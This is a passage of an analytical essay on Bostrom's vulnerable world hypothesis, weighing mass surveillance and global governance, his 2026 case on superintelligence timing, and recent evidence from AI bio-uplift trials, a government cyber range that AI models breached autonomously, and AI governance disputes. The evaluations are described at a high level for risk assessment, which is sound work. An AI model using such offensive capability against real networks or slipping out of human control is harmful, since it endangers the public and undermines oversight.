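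In the TED interview on Amara, Anderson suggested that people throughout history have responded to more powerful technology by centralizing power. Bostrom agreed that political units have grown, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nations. But those units had neighbours, so people could sometimes leave a bad one and could see that others did things differently. Bostrom acknowledges in the paper that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a bad enough ideology captured it, political progress might end, because the regime might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way.

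### Building the system in advance

Bostrom doubts that there would be enough time to act if the world waited until someone drew a black ball before giving up privacy or sovereignty. Both sides in the Cold War knew that nuclear weapons could destroy them, yet the world spent well over $10 trillion on the weapons. After decades of effort, governments had managed only limited disarmament. Bostrom admits that they dealt successfully with the damage to the ozone layer, but he thinks it would be reckless to count on another such success.

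A surveillance system would also take many years to build, but there might be only days or hours of warning. Bostrom asks readers to imagine that a top laboratory published a paper last week, and that a blogger is now posting a clever way for anybody to use it for mass destruction.

Bostrom suggests building the surveillance system beforehand and leaving most of its powers unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building it is a risk even if nobody intends to turn the key. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that the authorities can switch on only with a warrant. Sanchez warns that the authorities might respect the law for many years, but the system would be "difficult to dismantle" and might eventually fall into the hands of people who would use it against the public out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their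 own judgment.

One of Bostrom's two main replies is "structured transparency", which means designing the surveillance system so that using it requires permission from several independent parties. Each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision, with the rest redacted or anonymized. Bostrom thinks cryptography and machine learning might make this possible. He admits that people could subvert the project while building it, that flaws might appear only after years of normal use, and that other governments might copy the surveillance without the safeguards.

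His other reply is that a careful project begun in calm times might lower the risk of totalitarianism by preventing a worse one begun in a crisis. The point about timing is reasonable, since frightened governments do tend to write bad laws. But he assumes that the careful system would satisfy a frightened government. The government might remove the safeguards, and it would then have a working system on the first day of the emergency instead of several years later.

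Safety and speed are also in tension. If total surveillance has to begin within hours, the independent parties can't deliberate for long, and a would-be dictator could exploit any procedure for overriding them quickly. A system on standby helps only if someone notices the danger before the first devastating attack. That might work for bombs that destroy one city at a time. With a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, the first warning might be the attack itself, so the surveillance would have to be running already.

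### Trading one catastrophe for another

The hardest objection to answer is that permanent tyranny is itself an existential risk, so the remedy might cause the kind of disaster Bostrom most wants to avoid. In 2002 he listed a world government that uses surveillance to secure itself forever as an example of an existential risk, and he later told UnHerd that a bad enough surveillance dystopia could count as an existential catastrophe if nobody could ever overthrow it.

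Mass surveillance could be a bad trade by Bostrom's own standards, because humanity might recover from a disaster that killed 15% of people, while a regime that can detect every conspiracy might last forever. Suppose the chance of devastation is 10% without surveillance, and humanity would never recover from one in ten such disasters. The existential risk from black balls is then 1%. If surveillance eliminated the risk of devastation but created a 2% chance of permanent tyranny, it would save at least 120 million lives in expectation but double the existential risk. We would then have to reject it under Bostrom's 2013 rule of thumb, which is to maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

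These numbers are invented, and someone who expects engineered plagues to cause extinction will reach the opposite conclusion. But they show that proving the vulnerable world hypothesis wouldn't be enough to justify the Panopticon. The case for it also depends on how likely humanity is to recover from a disaster and how likely the surveillance is to become permanent tyranny, which could happen even if the urn contains no black ball.

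Bostrom says the hypothesis provides a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh. That reason's strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He gives no overall verdict, and in the TED interview on Amara he interrupted the discussion to stress the "huge downsides" and "massive risks" of both remedies. Ćirković dislikes the surveillance proposal but defends Bostrom against critics who think he wants it regardless of the danger.

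A commenter on the online essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* defends Bostrom in another way. The commenter argues that a black ball is a technology that devastates civilization by default, so anyone who replies that protective equipment would save us is denying that the technology is a black ball. If it is also available to a great many people, something like mass surveillance seems necessary. The logic is sound, but the case for surveillance then depends entirely on how likely such a technology is, which nobody knows.

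Surveillance would have drawbacks even if honest people ran it well. The legal scholar Neil Richards argues that people need privacy to develop new and unpopular ideas, and that being watched pushes them toward mainstream, boring ones. Bostrom similarly says that people might become "guarded and blandly conventional". He hopes that surveillance might also increase trust between strangers, although that trust would mean less if cameras guaranteed good behaviour.

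The system could also create new weaknesses. People who wanted to do enormous harm would have a reason to seek jobs inside it. Governments that believed it was infallible might neglect vaccines, stockpiles and other defences, and a single failure would then be much worse.

Some critics object more to how Bostrom presents the argument than to the argument itself. He published it in a policy journal, with a list of policy implications at the top, and wrote that he would say "almost nothing about the potential downsides" because they were already well known. Leaving the downsides to others would be sensible among philosophers, who can divide up the work, but it is riskier when addressing governments, because officials may well read only the list.

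### Narrower measures first

Bostrom recommends starting with much more modest measures. Governments could track dangerous biological materials and equipment, monitor scientists inside certain laboratories, and require biotech suppliers to check who their customers are. Research funders could ask whether a project would make bioterrorism easier for less skilled people. In the TED interview on Amara, he suggested limiting DNA synthesis to four or five places in the world. He would also promote better air filters, public health systems and protection for whistleblowers.

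Most of these measures would be worth having even if the hypothesis were false, since they would also help against natural epidemics or laboratory accidents. None of them requires watching everyone. But Bostrom warns that they cover only some dangers and may work only for a while. The United States, for example, has vetted people who work with dangerous pathogens more carefully since the anthrax attacks of 2001, yet someone who fails the check can still look for a country with laxer rules. The rules also mostly control samples of microbes, while the greater danger is increasingly the knowledge of how to make them.

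## Later statements and new evidence, 2020 to 2026

Since 2019 Bostrom has put more emphasis, at least in public, on the harm of being too cautious with technology. Harris has become more cautious and wants governments to control AI together. Researchers have also begun to test whether the power to destroy is spreading as the hypothesis assumes.

### Bostrom on surveillance

Bostrom discussed surveillance again in November 2023, in a video interview with Florence Read for UnHerd (2023) that also covered extinction and the benefits of AI. He accepted in that interview that a surveillance state nobody could overthrow might count as an existential catastrophe. He went further in a 2024 conversation with Spencer Greenberg, a mathematician who hosts the podcast Clearer Thinking. The transcript appears in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*.

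Bostrom seemed amused that some readers had taken the High-tech Panopticon for a proposal, despite its deliberately Orwellian "freedom tag". But he also thought this kind of surveillance was becoming possible, whether or not it was desirable. For decades, security agencies have been able to record everybody's phone calls, but human analysts had to go through them, so in practice the agencies could study only a few people of interest. AI can go through everything, so a government could use it to work out what each citizen thinks of the government and lower the social credit score of anyone with the wrong opinions. Using AI would also ease the staffing problem in the 2019 design.

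Greenberg asked for a version that wasn't a nightmare, and Bostrom suggested a village. In a small community, everybody knows what everybody else is like, and a swindler can't cheat one person and then move on to the next. On a global scale, that might mean a world without crime. But villagers watch each other on roughly equal terms, and neighbors gossip even about the mayor. Under global surveillance, most citizens couldn't see what the ministry reading their messages was doing.

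Bostrom said his gut feeling was with "the punks" who defy the state bureaucracy, but that on reflection he didn't know what would make the future go best and was closer to agnostic. His position had changed little, since he gave no overall verdict in the 2019 paper either.

Bostrom's guess about where a black ball would come from changed more. In 2024 he expected advanced AI fairly soon, so he thought the most likely source was an intermediate level of AI that arrives before superintelligence. It might be a tool for designing bioweapons, or it might disrupt society through automated propaganda or surveillance, which he had presented in 2019 as a protection against black balls.

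Bostrom thought AI was the most likely route to a single global authority, either because one actor becomes strong enough to impose itself or because AI makes agreements easier to reach. He could point only to "little bits and bobs" for anyone hoping to improve global coordination today. This is a problem for the 2019 argument, which requires reliable global governance before a black ball arrives.

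### The cost of waiting

Harris and Bostrom spoke again in episode 385 of Making Sense, released on 30 September 2024. By then Bostrom had published *Deep Utopia*, a book about what people would live for if technology solved all their practical problems. In *AI Utopia*, Harris (2024) lists topics that include the "twin concerns" of failing to make AI systems do what people want and failing to make progress. The list does not include surveillance or the urn.

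Bostrom has kept giving long interviews, including one with Joe Rogan that Shortform's *#2525* (2026) dates to 14 July 2026, but he explains the harm of delaying superintelligence most fully in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). He compares humanity to a heart patient considering risky surgery, and rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because doing nothing is also fatal, with about 170,000 people dying every day.

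His simplest model gives people alive today an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so in this model any risk below about 97% is worth taking. The limit is this high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

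More elaborate versions let safety research reduce the risk over time and account for people caring less about their thousandth year than their fiftieth. In these versions, the best delay is often a few years or less. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the actual system to study, so many of his scenarios favour building it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it.

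All of these models count only people who already exist, and the case for delay depends heavily on that choice. If superintelligence would prevent all of the 170,000 deaths that occur each day, delaying it by a year would mean losing about 62 million lives. If we count only the about 8.2 billion people now alive, the delay is worth it if it cuts the risk of extinction by about three quarters of a percentage point. If we also count the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's 2013 paper, a cut of less than a millionth of a percentage point is enough.

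Bostrom cites his own 2003 work showing that very long delays could be best if future people count and the delay lowers existential risk. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that he set that analysis aside for future work "which might never get done". His choice to develop the case for speed first is a change of emphasis, but it does not show that he has stopped caring about future generations.

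Bostrom warned in 2019 that his remedies could help entrench a tyranny. In 2026 he lists many ways a pause on AI could backfire, several of which apply to strong global control in general. Development might continue in secret or move to less cooperative states. An exemption for national security might push development into the military, with less democratic oversight and a greater risk of coups. Enforcing the pause might require a "strong control apparatus" that moves the world in a totalitarian direction.

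He also uses the vulnerable world hypothesis to argue for haste. AI that falls just short of superintelligence might spread the ability to make new bioweapons or enable vast swarms of drones, and a long pause at that stage would leave everyone exposed for longer. This argument holds only if superintelligence would protect people from those threats. If it is more dangerous than the AI that precedes it, pausing is safer.

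In *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. The description fits many of Bostrom's scenarios, but in others, where the risk starts high and falls gradually, the best choice under the model is to wait for years. Bostrom also says his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy.

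### Harris on a stop button

Harris found Bostrom's remedies startling in 2019, but by the end of 2025 he was asking for something close to one of them. In *#450 — More From Sam*, a Making Sense episode released on 30 December 2025, he said that a sane and competent American government would be forcing a global approach to AI. He wanted the world's democracies to form an alliance with enough leverage over China to "hit the stop button somehow". The alliance would offer to work with China on global problems and threaten to plunge it back into poverty by taking back supply chains. He did not propose ending AI development, which he thought no government would do.

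Harris was struck that some AI developers themselves put the chance of destroying humanity at around 20%. He compared this with the first atomic test, and said it would have been shocking if the physicists had gone ahead believing there was a 10% chance of igniting the atmosphere.

Harris's threat against China could make things worse, though. He gave 50-50 odds that the United States would bomb China if China were first to get a perfectly controlled, all-powerful AI. Chinese leaders facing an alliance that threatened to ruin them might think the same way. This is the kind of danger Bostrom calls Type-2a, where powerful states have an incentive to do something devastating.

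Sam Harris returned to the subject in April 2026, in episode 469, with Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology. Sam Harris lists coordination between the United States and China among their topics in *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*, and The Singju Post (2026) published a transcript. He asked how anyone in the arms race could slow down if a two-month lead might decide who controls the world and nobody wants an authoritarian state to get there first. Tristan Harris replied that there is no point in beating China to something nobody knows how to control. He said that America won the race to build social media and then governed it badly.

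Tristan Harris also argued that an AI race is harder to stop than a nuclear one. Each nuclear power could assume that the other did not want to annihilate everyone, which gave them a basis for cooperation. AI developers who think superintelligence is inevitable can tell themselves that somebody else would build it if they didn't. He suspects some would accept the end of humanity if they got to build its successor. That is speculation about a few executives' state of mind, but even if he is wrong, developers will keep racing as long as they believe their rivals won't stop.

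Tristan Harris and Sam Harris disagree with Bostrom about whether AI's benefits can protect against its dangers. Tristan Harris says they can't, because a cancer drug won't stop a pathogen designed to wipe out humanity, while the pathogen would make the drug irrelevant. Sam Harris called this asymmetry "crucial". But Bostrom counts defences against new bioweapons among the benefits of superintelligence. If he is right, those defences are a reason to develop superintelligence sooner, and the cancer drug example doesn't address that reason.

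Harris has moved toward supporting strong international control, at least for AI. His argument concerns governments and a handful of companies, so it supports inspecting data centres much more than putting a camera on every citizen. It also depends on who is in charge. He blames the lack of cooperation largely on Donald Trump and describes the American government as kleptocratic, so that government would be an odd choice to hold the power to stop AI development.

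### What novices can do in a laboratory

Robin Hanson asked for data showing that small groups were becoming more destructive. Researchers have since run controlled trials to test whether AI helps beginners with biology. These trials are directly relevant to Bostrom's Type-1 danger, a weapon that almost anyone could make.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 novices in the summer of 2025 and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Everyone attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus. About 5% of the AI group (roughly four people) completed the main sequence, compared with about 7% of the internet group (roughly five). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.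 The researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

AI helps much more with problems on paper. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave beginners written and computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. In a smaller trial described in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, people using the model scored about two and a half times as high as a control group on a written planning exercise.

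The gap probably exists because laboratory work takes manual skill and practice, which a chatbot can describe but can't supply. That is good news for now, because not everyone can make a weapon that requires such skill. But only about nine people in the laboratory trial completed the sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It also used models from mid-2025, and models are much better now.

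Even a real 1.4-fold improvement would be far short of a black ball. If AI raised attackers' success rate by 40% and changed nothing else, expected damage would rise by the same proportion. This would be very bad if the damage were already large, but it wouldn't turn a rare danger into near-certain devastation.

Bostrom would have limited DNA synthesis to a few sites worldwide, but actual rules were much looser, at least through 2025. A 2024 American framework required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, but it did not bind privately funded buyers. In May 2025, an executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and they missed the deadline. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025. Under such uneven rules, a customer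 turned away by one supplier can try another.

### What AI can do to a network

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* on 1 December 2026. The two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in, so both models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

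This is the sort of evidence Hanson asked for. Anders Sandberg had found that the most destructive weapons still needed large support teams, but here the team is software. At the same price per attempt, ten thousand attacks would cost about $1.7 million, which a rich cult or criminal gang could afford.

However, the test favored the attacker because the models ran without safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Devastating civilization would also be much harder than breaking into a company. An attacker would have to disable a great many essential systems at once and stop people from repairing them, and the test did not measure that.

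Figures from real software seem less alarming. Clubic (November 2026), in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, reported that the number of flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI, and found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

But because the total has more than doubled, a constant share means that the number of exploited flaws has more than doubled too. At 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 from 2025. The 1.4% share suggests that cheap AI has not yet let amateurs turn most new flaws into attacks. It doesn't measure how much damage each attack did, and it excludes attacks that nobody has noticed. It is also an average, so it could look normal just before someone used a single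 flaw to cause a disaster.

Defenders against hacking can run the same model as attackers on their own network and fix the flaws it finds, whereas knowing how to build one of Bostrom's easy nuclear weapons wouldn't protect a city from it. Much therefore depends on whether defenders get the best models first and can repair flaws faster than attackers find them.

### Who sets the limits

Bostrom hoped that a surveillance system could require permission from several independent parties. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how hard that may be to arrange. The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that Anthropic had wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain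 risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026.

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, noted that the majority in the September appeals ruling accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the September ruling, which still stood in mid-November.

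The case bears on Bostrom's safeguards because Anthropic tried to act as an outside check and the government treated its power to do so as a threat. One can reasonably argue that an unelected company should not have a veto over national defence. A court or legislature would be a more legitimate check, but Bostrom's design would still need a government willing to accept one. The case has little to do with preventive policing as Bostrom meant it. It is also not evidence that anyone was building a Panopticon, since refusing to rule out mass surveillance is not the same as planning it.

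Britain's proposal is closer to the global governance half of Bostrom's remedy. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026, in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reported that he wanted international principles before a dedicated British law.

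The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there could reach further than the alliance of democracies Harris wants. But Bostrom's global governance has to work even when a country believes its vital security interests are at stake, and the G20 has no power to enforce what its members agree. Disclosure and independent checks could still help, because governments are more likely to hold back if they can see their rivals doing the same. The Compact would do what Bostrom asked only if a government that thought it was about to win the race let outsiders inspect its most advanced systems, and stopped if they told it to.
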